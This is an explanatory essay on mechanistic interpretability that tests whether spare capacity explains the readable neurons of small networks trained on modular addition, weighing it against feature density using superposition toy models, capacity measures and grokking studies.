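# Spare capacity in networks trained on one skill, and whether it explains their readable neurons

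## The spare-capacity argument and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, what procedure turns its input into its output. Some of the field's clearest results concern very small networks that have learned one narrow task, such as adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Individual neurons in those networks often have a role that a short phrase can describe, but such neurons are scarce in language models. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the field's vocabulary, cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model. The explanation captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2%.

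The spare-capacity argument is one explanation of why small networks trained on one skill have readable neurons. A single skill needs few internal signals, and a typical small network has far more neurons than signals, so no neuron has to carry two signals at once. If this is right, the neurons are readable because the network has more of them than it needs, and findings about small networks may carry over badly to large models, where many skills share the same layers.

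### Networks, features and modular arithmetic

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it. The weights are most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes in small steps until the outputs are right. A transformer, the design used in today's language models, combines these layers with attention, a mechanism that moves information between positions in the input.

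A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives examples such as "this text is Python code" and says the notion is fuzzy. In a network that adds numbers, a typical feature is a wave of one frequency over those numbers. A circuit is the part of the weights and neurons that carries out one computation. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, such as pictures of dice and pictures of poets. The distinction is not strict, and Nanda would still call a neuron monosemantic if it fired strongly for one feature and weakly for a few others.

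Modular arithmetic is arithmetic that wraps around at some number p, the modulus, as hours wrap around at 12. With p = 113, adding 100 and 20 gives 7. The task suits experiments because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

Networks that learn this task often grok, meaning that they soon answer every training example correctly while failing on nearly all the others, then begin to get the unseen sums right thousands of training steps later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced the delay to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Their network memorised the training answers first, then slowly built a general method alongside them. The general method works with smaller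 weights, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some comparable pressure, their networks did not grok. Memorised answers therefore take up capacity early in training that is free later, so a count of free neurons applies only to the point in training at which it is made.

### Four claims that can fail separately

In a list of open problems for people entering the field, Nanda also called work on algorithmic tasks "interpretability on easy mode". He gave several reasons: the network usually learns a single task, whereas a language model has to learn everything about language; the researcher knows the correct answers and the best solution in advance; and the networks are tiny. He did not explain why learning a single task should produce cleaner neurons.

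A mechanism was already available from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who asked why some models and tasks have many clean neurons while others have almost none. Their hypothesis was that networks often represent more features than they have neurons and accept some mixing as the price. Joined to Nanda's remark about single tasks, it yields an argument in four steps:

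1. One narrow skill needs only a few features.
2. The network has more neurons than those features require.
3. Polysemantic neurons come from a shortage of neurons.
4. So a network with one skill has readable neurons, and it would lose them if several skills had to fit into too little room.

The claim that a narrow skill needs few features seems safe for modular addition, since Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five key frequencies. A narrow skill that fails without dozens of features would be evidence against the claim. It isn't enough to find a network that uses thirty frequencies for addition, because the network may use more than the task needs. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) points out that addition modulo p offers p/2 equivalent frequencies, rounded down, which is 56 for p = 113. It also finds that prolonged weight decay spreads the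 computation over more of them, because many weak copies use less total weight than one strong copy.

Having 512 neurons in that transformer's one neuron layer and only five frequencies doesn't establish that it has surplus neurons, because frequencies are things the network stores, while neurons do the computing. The network has to multiply waves together, and a single ReLU neuron cannot multiply, so several must combine to approximate one product. Experiments are needed to find out how many neurons each frequency requires. The surplus claim would be in doubt if narrower networks failed to learn the task, or if removing almost any small group of neurons damaged the answers. Training narrower networks is the better test, because a trained network can come to depend on neurons that it could have learned the task without.

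Most of the dispute is about whether neurons become polysemantic because of a shortage of capacity. Finding polysemantic neurons in a layer with room to spare would count against that explanation. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which develops the shortage theory, describes how a limited number of neurons forces a trade-off between features, but it also notes that polysemanticity has other causes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that nobody has measured how much each proposed cause contributes in a trained model. A shortage also doesn't always produce polysemantic neurons. When features are active on most inputs, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues respond to a shortage by keeping the most important features and dropping the rest. A network short of capacity can therefore keep its neurons readable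 but perform worse.

The conclusion has two halves, and evidence for one does little to support the other. A one-skill network with ample width and mixed neurons would refute the first half. Finding clean neurons in many one-skill networks would support it only weakly, because such networks are also tiny and have a known solution, so the researcher knows what to look for. Impressions of cleanness are also unreliable. Shi and colleagues cite work in which the inputs that most activated a random mixture of neurons formed a coherent-looking pattern about as often as the inputs that most activated a real neuron. A measurement, such as the share of a neuron's activity that one feature accounts for, is therefore better evidence than looking at the inputs that activate it most.

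Adding a second skill is not enough to test the second half of the argument. Two circuits may fit side by side in a layer with hundreds of neurons, in which case the network still has enough room. Or the skills may share features. Subtracting b is the same as adding p − b, so one set of waves could in principle serve both addition and subtraction. The clearest test would use a network that is demonstrably short of room and still performs all its tasks. If its neurons stayed clean, the argument would be wrong. Mixing that appeared as soon as a second task was added, with many neurons still idle, would be nearly as damaging, because something besides lack of room would be causing it.

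Nanda's list contains the beginnings of this experiment. In Problem 3.11, Nanda proposes training one model on several well-understood algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition and modular subtraction with a separate output for each, and comparing it with models that learned each task alone. Nanda asks whether the joint model learns the same circuits, what happens to grokking, and "Is there superposition?" Because the single-task circuits are already known, a change in them should be visible. But the problem as written doesn't include varying the width or establishing that spare capacity is scarce, and without that step a clean result is hard to interpret. *Model multitasking can a model learn two different tasks* later studied the same two operations. Nanda and colleagues were cautious about their own network, noting that a single circuit solves its task, whereas larger models use more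 and larger circuits.

### Mixed neurons with nothing in short supply

Problem 3.11 is about superposition, a way of storing features along overlapping directions from which each feature can still be read back. This lets a layer hold more features than it has dimensions. People in the field often conflate superposition with polysemanticity, which is an observation about neurons rather than a way of storing features.

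"Direction" here has its ordinary geometric sense. If a layer has two neurons, each of its states can be plotted as a point in the plane, with one neuron's activity on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. A feature corresponds to the direction in which the point moves as the feature gets stronger. With two features of strengths f₁ and f₂, the simplest arrangement places each feature along its own axis, so the first neuron's activity is f₁, the second's is f₂, and both neurons are monosemantic.

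Shi and colleagues rotate this arrangement by 45 degrees. The activities become

n₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and n₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Now each neuron responds to both features, so anyone inspecting the neurons one at a time would call both polysemantic. Yet the two feature directions are still at right angles, so (n₁ + n₂)/√2 gives back f₁ exactly and (n₂ − n₁)/√2 gives back f₂. Two dimensions are enough to hold two features without overlap. A third feature would force some pair to overlap, because a plane cannot hold three directions all at right angles to one another, and no rotation could remove that overlap.

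According to Nanda, a neuron layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons can also occur without that excess. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore don't show that a layer has too few neurons for its features.

One might object that the rotation is a trick that real neurons would not tolerate. There is something to this. If f₂ is larger than f₁, then n₁ is negative, a ReLU sets it to zero, and the original strengths are no longer recoverable. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes are special, and Elhage and colleagues argue that this can encourage features to line up with them. But it is an incentive and no more than that. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives several reasons why the alignment might fail. Training can stop at a solution that works well but still mixes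 unrelated features by accident, and two features that usually occur together may end up sharing a neuron. Sometimes the computation itself calls for mixing. The essay's example is a network of four ReLU neurons that learned to multiply two numbers x and y. A natural way to do so uses the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,

with neurons that respond to the sum and the difference. Someone who expected an "x neuron" and a "y neuron" would find four polysemantic ones, with only two inputs to represent. Someone who took x + y and x − y as the features would find the same neurons clean.

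The same ambiguity applies to the arithmetic networks. A neuron that follows a wave of one frequency fires for scattered numbers with no obvious connection, and it counts as monosemantic only once a researcher has thought of the wave. The essay offers no demonstrated case of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and it grants that superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of what people observe.

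### Spare neurons, spare dimensions, spare parameters

Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that this literature calls "capacity", including a score for how far each feature has a dimension to itself. For the spare-capacity argument, the main distinction is between neurons, dimensions and parameters, and a network can be full by one of these counts but nearly empty by another.

Counting neurons is the most direct approach, since the argument is about neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counted them in networks that had learned modular addition with a standard training method, and found that about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were nearly unused.

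Counting dimensions, by contrast, measures how many independent directions the network uses. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the output depends on ten directions in the 512-neuron layer, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. All 512 neurons could be in use and the count would still be ten, because many neurons can contribute to the same direction. The network represents each number as a 128-dimensional vector, so even all 56 available frequencies, at two dimensions each, would fit without overlapping. The redundant frequencies that build up under weight decay occupy some of the dimensions that the task doesn't need.

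Parameters are even more plentiful. The same transformer has 128 × 512 weights leading into its neurons and as many leading out, about 131,000 in all, or roughly ten for every sum it could ever face. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) treats features as directions in the space of all the weights, and superposition as the overlap of several features within a small part of that space. This overlap need not produce any polysemantic neurons, since two tasks may draw on the same weights because they use the same feature. The paper also gives evidence that directions that look spare may be needed for grokking. Less than 1% of the variation in the training updates lay outside the main directions along which the weights moved, yet the networks never grokked when the experimenters removed a tenth or more of that remainder.

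## Toy networks with more features than neurons

The idea that a shortage of neurons makes them polysemantic comes mostly from experiments on artificial data that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so we can't say by how much the features outnumber the neurons. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features. Each input to their networks was a list of numbers, and each position in the list counted as one feature. In the basic task, the network had to reproduce the list after passing it through a layer with fewer neurons than entries in the list.

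This let them choose how often each feature appeared. Each feature took a random value between 0 and 1 on a chosen share of inputs, called its density, and was zero on the rest. A sparse feature has a low density. They also made some features more important than others by penalising errors on them more heavily.

### From clean neurons to mixed ones

One of these copying networks had ten features and five ReLU neurons. Each feature was three-quarters as important as the one before it. Training networks this small often produced poor solutions, so Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 of them for each case and examined the one with the lowest error.

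| Density of each feature | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Every row has ten features and five neurons, and only the density changes. When the features are common, the network keeps just five of them, one per neuron, but when they are rare it keeps all ten and every neuron carries several. In the last row, the ten features correspond to the ten possible pairs of neurons.

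Elhage and colleagues saw a weakness in this experiment. Copying a number doesn't require a ReLU, so the ReLU only hinders the network, which avoids its effect where possible. They therefore switched to a task that does require one, computing absolute values, with features that now ranged from −1 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can do this for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When trained with three features and six neurons, the network did exactly this, using two separate neurons for each feature.

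Elhage and colleagues then gave a network 100 features and only 40 neurons. The recipe needs two neurons per feature, so the layer had room for 20 of them. When the features were active on every input, or on 30% of inputs, each neuron still represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 3%, a small group of neurons carried many unimportant features each. This group grew as the density fell further, although the neurons for the most important features tended to stay unmixed. By 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. They judged the degree of mixing by eye from plots of the weights, which is good enough for the two ends of the range but leaves the density at which mixing starts uncertain.

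The spare-capacity argument uses only part of the theory that Elhage and colleagues built on these networks. At a density of 30%, the absolute-value network had 160 fewer neurons than features, yet none of its neurons were polysemantic, so a shortage of neurons did not produce polysemantic neurons by itself. The evidence that spare capacity keeps neurons from becoming polysemantic is even weaker. It comes from the small network with six neurons, and other experiments have found polysemantic neurons in layers with spare capacity.

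### Fractions of a dimension

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* offers a way to measure how features divide up a layer. It defines the capacity of feature i as

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

where w_i is the direction along which the layer stores feature i, and the sum runs over all the features, including i itself. The product w_i · w_j is zero when two directions are at right angles, and its size grows as they line up. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Overlap lowers the figure, and a feature that the layer doesn't store has a capacity of 0. The capacities of all the features together cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

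Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. The product of each direction with itself is 1, and its product with either of the others is cos 120° = −1/2. So

C = 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Three features with 2/3 of a dimension each use up the two dimensions of the plane. Dropping one feature and placing the other two at right angles also uses both dimensions, since 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The formula doesn't predict which arrangement training will produce.

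The arrangements produce different errors. Suppose, as Shi and colleagues do, that the three features are never negative, and that the network reads each one back by measuring the layer's state along that feature's direction and applying a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the three measurements are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so all three readings are correct. If two features are active with equal strength, each is read back at half strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer is in the same state as when none is active. Splitting the plane three ways therefore causes no errors as long as no two features are active together.

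A high capacity doesn't mean that the neurons are readable. In the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation, the two features each have a capacity of 1, but both neurons are polysemantic.

### When sharing a dimension pays

Shi and colleagues also give an example small enough to solve completely, with two features and one dimension to store them in. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

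The network could store the first feature and always output 0 for the second. The second output would be wrong whenever that feature was active, so the expected squared error would be p. Or the network could store the difference, h = f₁ − f₂, and read 1 as "only the first is active", −1 as "only the second" and 0 as "neither". Both readings are wrong when both features are active, which happens with probability p², and otherwise both are right, so the expected error is 2p². Storing the difference is better when 2p² < p, which means p < 1/2.

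With p = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 if the network keeps only one of the two features and 0.02 if they share a neuron. With p = 0.9, the losses are 0.9 and 1.62. Dropping a feature adds loss every time that feature is active, while sharing adds loss only when both are active at once, and as p falls this becomes rare much faster than either feature does.

The threshold of one half depends on what the network is allowed to guess. As Shi and colleagues note, the first strategy improves if the network reports the average value of the missing feature instead of 0. Its loss then falls to p(1 − p), and the sharing scheme above has the lower loss only when p is below 1/3. If the sharing scheme may also make its best guess whenever h is 0, it again has the lower loss at every p below 1/2.

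Even with too few neurons and sparse features, a network may not share neurons between features when it has to compute something instead of storing it. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. In 2025 Braun and colleagues reported that it beat a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, and they inferred that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that the task contained an unintended extra term, and that the advantage disappeared without it. On the corrected task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that training on squared error gave a network that handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more, each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. Elhage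 and colleagues did get shared neurons with squared error in the absolute-value network, so the outcome must depend on the task or the set-up as well as on the error measure.

### Dense waves in a network that only adds

These results suggest another explanation for the readable neurons of a network that does only modular addition. Its features may not share neurons because the features are dense, and its spare neurons may have little to do with it. For an odd prime modulus such as 113, the cosine wave of a key frequency is never exactly zero at any of the numbers being added, and the sine wave is zero only at 0, so the features are active on practically every input. The toy networks with features that dense had clean neurons even when they had far fewer neurons than features. The explanation is only an inference from those toy networks.

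Both explanations predict clean neurons in a wide network with one skill, but a narrow network could distinguish them. If spare capacity keeps neurons clean, removing it should produce mixing. If density keeps them clean, a narrower network should lose frequencies and eventually accuracy, but its remaining neurons should stay clean.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on two other narrow tasks, reversing a sequence and sorting one. They forced the activity inside small transformers through fewer and fewer dimensions. To count features, they trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They then calculated how many equally used features would give the same spread of activity. The count settled at 12 for reversal and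 10 for sorting, although the reversal network started with 45 dimensions. As the number of dimensions fell, the number of features per dimension increased to one but rose no higher. Further reductions removed features, and eventually the networks failed at the task.

The density explanation predicts this result, and Bereska and colleagues suggest that a lack of sparsity is probably the cause. They describe the work as exploratory, and they did not test whether making the same tasks sparser would lead to sharing. They also counted features per dimension, which does not show how readable the individual neurons were. Still, superposition did not appear in these narrow tasks even though capacity was scarce.

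### Features that can be negative

The one-dimensional example doesn't transfer directly to waves, because it relies on features that are never negative, and waves take both signs. If f₁ = −1 and f₂ = 0, the stored difference is −1, and the network wrongly outputs a nonzero value for the second feature. Sharing is still possible, since the features in the absolute-value network were also signed, but the threshold of one half has no direct meaning for waves.

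*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* has a model that allows for signs. The task is to compute a weighted sum of the squares of independent features that average zero, using fewer neurons than there are features. The expected error is

(k − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)².

Here v_i is the importance of feature i. The first sum penalizes storing features at the wrong strength, and the second penalizes overlap. The quantity k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average square. It is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. As k rises, the penalty for overlap shrinks relative to the penalty for neglecting a feature. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* derives a threshold of 3, above which features of moderate importance share dimensions. At or below it, the best solution gives each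 feature either a whole dimension or none.

For a cosine over a full cycle, the average square is 1/2 and the average fourth power is 3/8, so k = (3/8)/(1/4) = 1.5. This suggests that waves active on every input should not share neurons. The calculation is only suggestive, because the model assumes independent features, and two waves over the same number are both determined by that number.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) reach a similar but more general result in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. They studied a copying network much like the original one, but with signed features of equal importance that greatly outnumber the dimensions. With d dimensions and density p, giving some features a dimension each reduces the error by an amount proportional to pd. For a cubic activation function, they prove that sharing dimensions can raise this reduction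 to the order of pd³ when p is below roughly 1/d³, an improvement by a factor of order d². For dense features, sharing improves on separate dimensions by at most a constant factor, but the proof assumes that feature values cluster around zero, roughly as in a bell curve. It doesn't cover waves, because a cosine's values are mostly near its two extremes.

### What changes when a network has several skills

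Adding skills to a network changes both conditions. There are more features to fit in, and each skill's features may be active only on inputs that require that skill. In the model with squares, making a feature zero on all but a fraction q of inputs divides its kurtosis by q. A wave's kurtosis then becomes 1.5/q, which exceeds 3 when q is below one half. In a network with three equally frequent skills, a wave used by only one of them would have a kurtosis of 4.5, and sharing could become useful for features that a single-skill network would have kept apart or dropped. This too is an inference, and it wouldn't hold for a wave that all the skills use, which would stay as dense as before.

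Sharing dimensions also causes the least error when the features belong to skills that no input needs at the same time. In the example with one dimension, errors occur only when both features are active at once, so if they never are, sharing causes no error. Elhage and colleagues found that a network stored features in opposite directions when only one feature in a set could be active at a time. When all the features in a set were active together, the network placed them at right angles if it could. The researchers also trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the members of each set always appeared together. The directions within each set were nearly at right angles, and the overlap was between the two sets.

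Skills may well behave like those sets. If so, a researcher who tested a network on one skill at a time would see little overlap and discover it only by comparing the skills. The experiment concerned directions, so it doesn't show what individual neurons would look like. It also doesn't show how many whole circuits a layer can hold, which is a separate problem with its own bounds.

If researchers test the spare-capacity argument by adding skills to a network and its neurons become mixed, the cause could be the larger number of features or their lower density. Varying how often each skill comes up, while keeping the width and the set of skills fixed, would help separate these two causes.

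### Training examples as features

So far the number of features has depended on the task, but it can also depend on the training data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the copying network on limited sets of examples. Each input had 10,000 features with a density of 0.1%, and the layer had two dimensions, so its states could be drawn as points in a plane.

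With a small training set of T examples, the directions of the features looked like a jumble, but the states that the examples produced formed the corners of a regular polygon with T sides. The network was storing each example as a feature, using 2/T of a dimension for each. With a large training set, it stored five of the 10,000 real features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Training sets of intermediate size gave messier results that fitted neither description.

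Memorised examples meet both conditions for sharing. They can outnumber the neurons, and they are extremely sparse, because each is active on only one of the T training inputs and no two are active together. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, found that networks switched to real features once the training set contained each feature about ten times. Changing the strength of weight decay did not change this threshold, but the rule held less closely in networks with more dimensions.

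A network trained on a narrow task may therefore still have many features while it is memorising. If it had memorised a third of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, it might be storing more than 4,000 examples in a layer of 512 neurons. The comparison with Henighan and colleagues' networks is loose, because sums share numbers, while the inputs to those networks were deliberately chosen to have almost nothing in common. But it fits what Bereska and colleagues measured as a small network learned addition modulo 53. Their feature count was high during memorisation and dropped sharply when the network began to solve sums it had not seen. They interpret the early features as a lookup table held in superposition, although they can't tell from the count alone whether each one was a memorised sum.

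## Addition modulo 113: a transformer with one skill

The usual example of a one-skill network with readable neurons is the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. They worked out nearly all of its method from its weights, so it is a good network for comparing the number of features with the number of neurons.

The network's input consists of the numbers a and b and an equals sign, and its answer is produced at the position of the equals sign. A table of learned values, the embedding, supplies a vector for each number. One attention layer with four heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) brings information about a and b to the equals sign. A single layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes that information, and a final set of weights turns the neurons' activity into a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network's answer is the number with the highest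 score. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 sums, with weight decay, for 40,000 passes through the training set. It began to solve the unseen sums after about 10,000 passes.

### Adding by rotation

The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. Take a frequency k, a whole number from 1 to 56, and place the number a at k × a/113 of a full turn. Whole turns make no difference to a position, so adding two positions automatically wraps around at 113. For one frequency, with w = 2πk/113, the method has four steps:

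1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these together and combine the products:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up these scores over all the frequencies it uses.

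The third step needs no neurons because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for a given candidate c, so they can be weights. Only the second step multiplies two quantities that both change with the input.

For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 is at 44/113 of a turn, because 14 × 100 = 1,400 leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113. The number 20 is at 54/113. Their cosines are −0.768 and −0.990, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.139. The second step gives a cosine of 0.67 and a sine of −0.74, which is the point at 98/113 of a turn. The correct answer, 7, is at the same point because 14 × 7 = 98, so its score is cos 0 = 1.

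A single frequency barely separates right answers from wrong ones. At frequency 14, when the correct answer is 7, the candidate 15 scores 0.998 because 14 × 8 = 112, which puts it just 1/113 short of a whole turn from 7. Every other frequency has the same weakness because 113 is prime, so some wrong answer always lies 1/113 of a turn from the right one. But the near misses differ between frequencies. At frequency 35, the candidate 15 is nearly opposite the correct answer and scores −0.990.

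The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5, the candidate 15 would score 1.40, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 23 and 104, would each score 2.59.

### One frequency per neuron, many neurons per frequency

Nanda and colleagues tested whether individual neurons each depend on one frequency by trying to reproduce each neuron's activity with a formula built from a single key frequency. The formula could use the sines and cosines of a and b at that frequency, and products of two of them. It accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%). The outgoing weights fitted the same pattern. For example, the 44 neurons best matched by frequency 14 affected the scores almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

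They also checked that the network's answers depended on these waves. When they replaced the activity of all 433 neurons with the fitted formulas, accuracy didn't change and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3%. When they kept only the parts of the formulas that represent cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), the loss fell by 77%, so most of what they discarded was noise for this task. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, but removing any of the other 51 didn't raise it.

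That leaves 79 neurons below the threshold. They might mix frequencies, be almost inactive, or follow one frequency imperfectly. The replacement test can't show which, because Nanda and colleagues didn't replace those neurons. The threshold is also fairly loose, since a neuron could pass it with a noticeable trace of a second frequency.

The 433 neurons are therefore monosemantic only in a limited sense. Each responds mainly to one frequency, but many neurons share each frequency. Frequency 14 has 44 neurons, and the other four frequencies have 389, or about 97 each. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that neurons with the same frequency have different phases, meaning that their waves peak at different numbers. Each wave is therefore a blend of sine and cosine. Someone who counted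 sine and cosine as separate features would call the neurons polysemantic, but frequency seems the more natural unit, because a sine is only a cosine shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

The neurons that share a frequency are not simply duplicates. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out what a single neuron contributes in a simpler network, one with no attention and with neurons that square their input. If the neuron has phase φ, its contribution to the score of candidate c is proportional to

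cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the brackets favours the correct answer. The other two favour candidates that depend on the neuron's phase, and they cancel when the network adds the contributions of neurons with suitably spread phases. Three equally strong neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough, because doubling or quadrupling those phases spaces them evenly around the circle.

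By that count, five frequencies would need 15 squaring neurons. ReLU neurons produce further unwanted terms, so more of them are probably needed, and McCracken and colleagues describe the number required per frequency as an open problem. The transformer has about 100 neurons for each of its five frequencies, which looks like a large surplus, though its exact size is not yet known.

### How many frequencies addition needs

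The number of frequencies varies between networks trained on this task. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points, the networks used three or four frequencies. In other variations the number ranged from two, in a network trained on 80% of the sums, to nine, in one trained with dropout, a method that silences random neurons at each training step. The network with two frequencies answered more than 99.95% of unseen sums correctly, but those two frequencies accounted for only 64% of the variation in its scores, compared with 95% for the five in the main network, so the network may also have relied on something else.

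McCracken and colleagues argue that a handful of frequencies is enough. They suppose that a network picks m frequencies at random and weights them equally, then estimate how far the correct answer's score will exceed every other. Once m exceeds the natural logarithm of the modulus, which is 4.7 for 113, their approximate calculation gives at least an even chance that this lead is greater than about 0.16m. The argument allows the number of frequencies to grow slowly with the modulus, and when they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number grew roughly logarithmically.

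Yet some networks that learn the same skill use every available frequency. Earlier work found all (p − 1)/2 frequencies in networks with one hidden layer (a layer of neurons between input and output) and no embedding. Each number enters these networks as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. When McCracken and colleagues added either a trainable embedding or more hidden layers, the number of frequencies dropped to a handful. None of these networks had attention, so it can't be the reason for the difference. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know what the reason is.

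This doesn't contradict the claim that addition needs few features, but the task alone doesn't determine how many a particular network uses. A one-hidden-layer network with 512 neurons that uses all 56 frequencies has about nine neurons per frequency, far fewer than the transformer has.

The count also depends on how features are defined. McCracken and colleagues describe the neurons as detectors of approximate cosets. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60, an evenly spaced set called a coset. Modulo 113 there are no exact repeats, but a wave of frequency 14 nearly repeats every eight numbers. If a neuron with this frequency responds most to 0, it responds almost as much to 8 and 105, slightly less to 16 and 97, and less with each further step of eight. The numbers within a few steps of 0 form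 an approximate coset. Each neuron narrows the answer to one such set, and neurons with different frequencies together identify the number their sets share.

This describes the same neurons but changes the number of features. Every frequency has 113 approximate cosets, one centred on each number, so two neurons with the same frequency but different phases detect different features. By that count, the 433 neurons could represent hundreds of features instead of five, and the claim that addition needs few features would look much weaker. One reason to prefer the lower count is that the output uses only two directions for each frequency.

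### Networks with less room

In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) proved that, at a width they specify, single-frequency neurons are the best solution for a one-hidden-layer network that adds k numbers modulo a prime p. The best solution is the one with the largest margin, which is the lead of the correct answer's score over the highest wrong score, on the input where that lead is smallest. The total size of the weights is fixed, because otherwise a network could increase its margin by scaling them up.

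They proved that when a maximum-margin network that adds k numbers modulo p has at least 2^(2k−2) × (p − 1) neurons, each neuron has exactly one frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron. For two numbers and p = 113, that minimum is 4 × 112 = 448 neurons, or eight for each of the 56 frequencies.

This result rests on several assumptions that don't hold for the transformer. For two inputs, the neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. The theorem also measures the total size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, while ordinary weight decay adds up squares. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies both its output and the cube of its size by eight, so the total is the same whether one neuron does a job or several identical neurons share it. The square of its size rises only fourfold, so under ordinary weight decay the total is smaller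 when fewer neurons do the job.

Finally, the link to training holds for networks that reach the lowest value of the loss, with a penalty on weight size that shrinks towards zero. Real training may not reach that point. But Li and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a trained network that added four numbers modulo 47. It had 2,944 neurons, the number the theorem gives for that task, and nearly every neuron had a single frequency.

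The theorem partly supports the spare-capacity argument, since it shows that clean neurons are the best solution once the network has enough neurons. But that solution uses all 56 frequencies, so having enough neurons doesn't mean that some are idle. The theorem also doesn't cover narrower networks. Li and colleagues note that a smaller width might be enough, and even if the largest margin did require 448 neurons, a network with a smaller margin can still answer correctly.

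Swaroop (2026) tested narrower networks directly in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, training one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 97 with one-hot inputs and ordinary weight decay. There were three networks at each of nine widths from 16 to 512 neurons. All those with 192 neurons or more exceeded 99% accuracy on unseen sums. Those with 128 or fewer fell short of near-perfect accuracy, but Swaroop still describes the accuracy at 96 and 128 as high, so the failure is gradual. The theorem's width for this modulus is 384, twice what these networks needed. A layer of 512 neurons was therefore well over twice as wide as necessary, even in an architecture that uses nearly all the frequencies. This is good evidence for the surplus that the spare-capacity argument assumes, but the 192 figure doesn't carry over to the transformer, which has an embedding and attention and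 uses far fewer frequencies.

Swaroop also built networks by hand, giving each neuron one frequency and random phases. The ReLU versions used square waves as input weights because the trained networks had learned roughly that shape, with weights that switched between a high and a low level instead of following a smooth curve. The squaring versions in the table used cosine waves.

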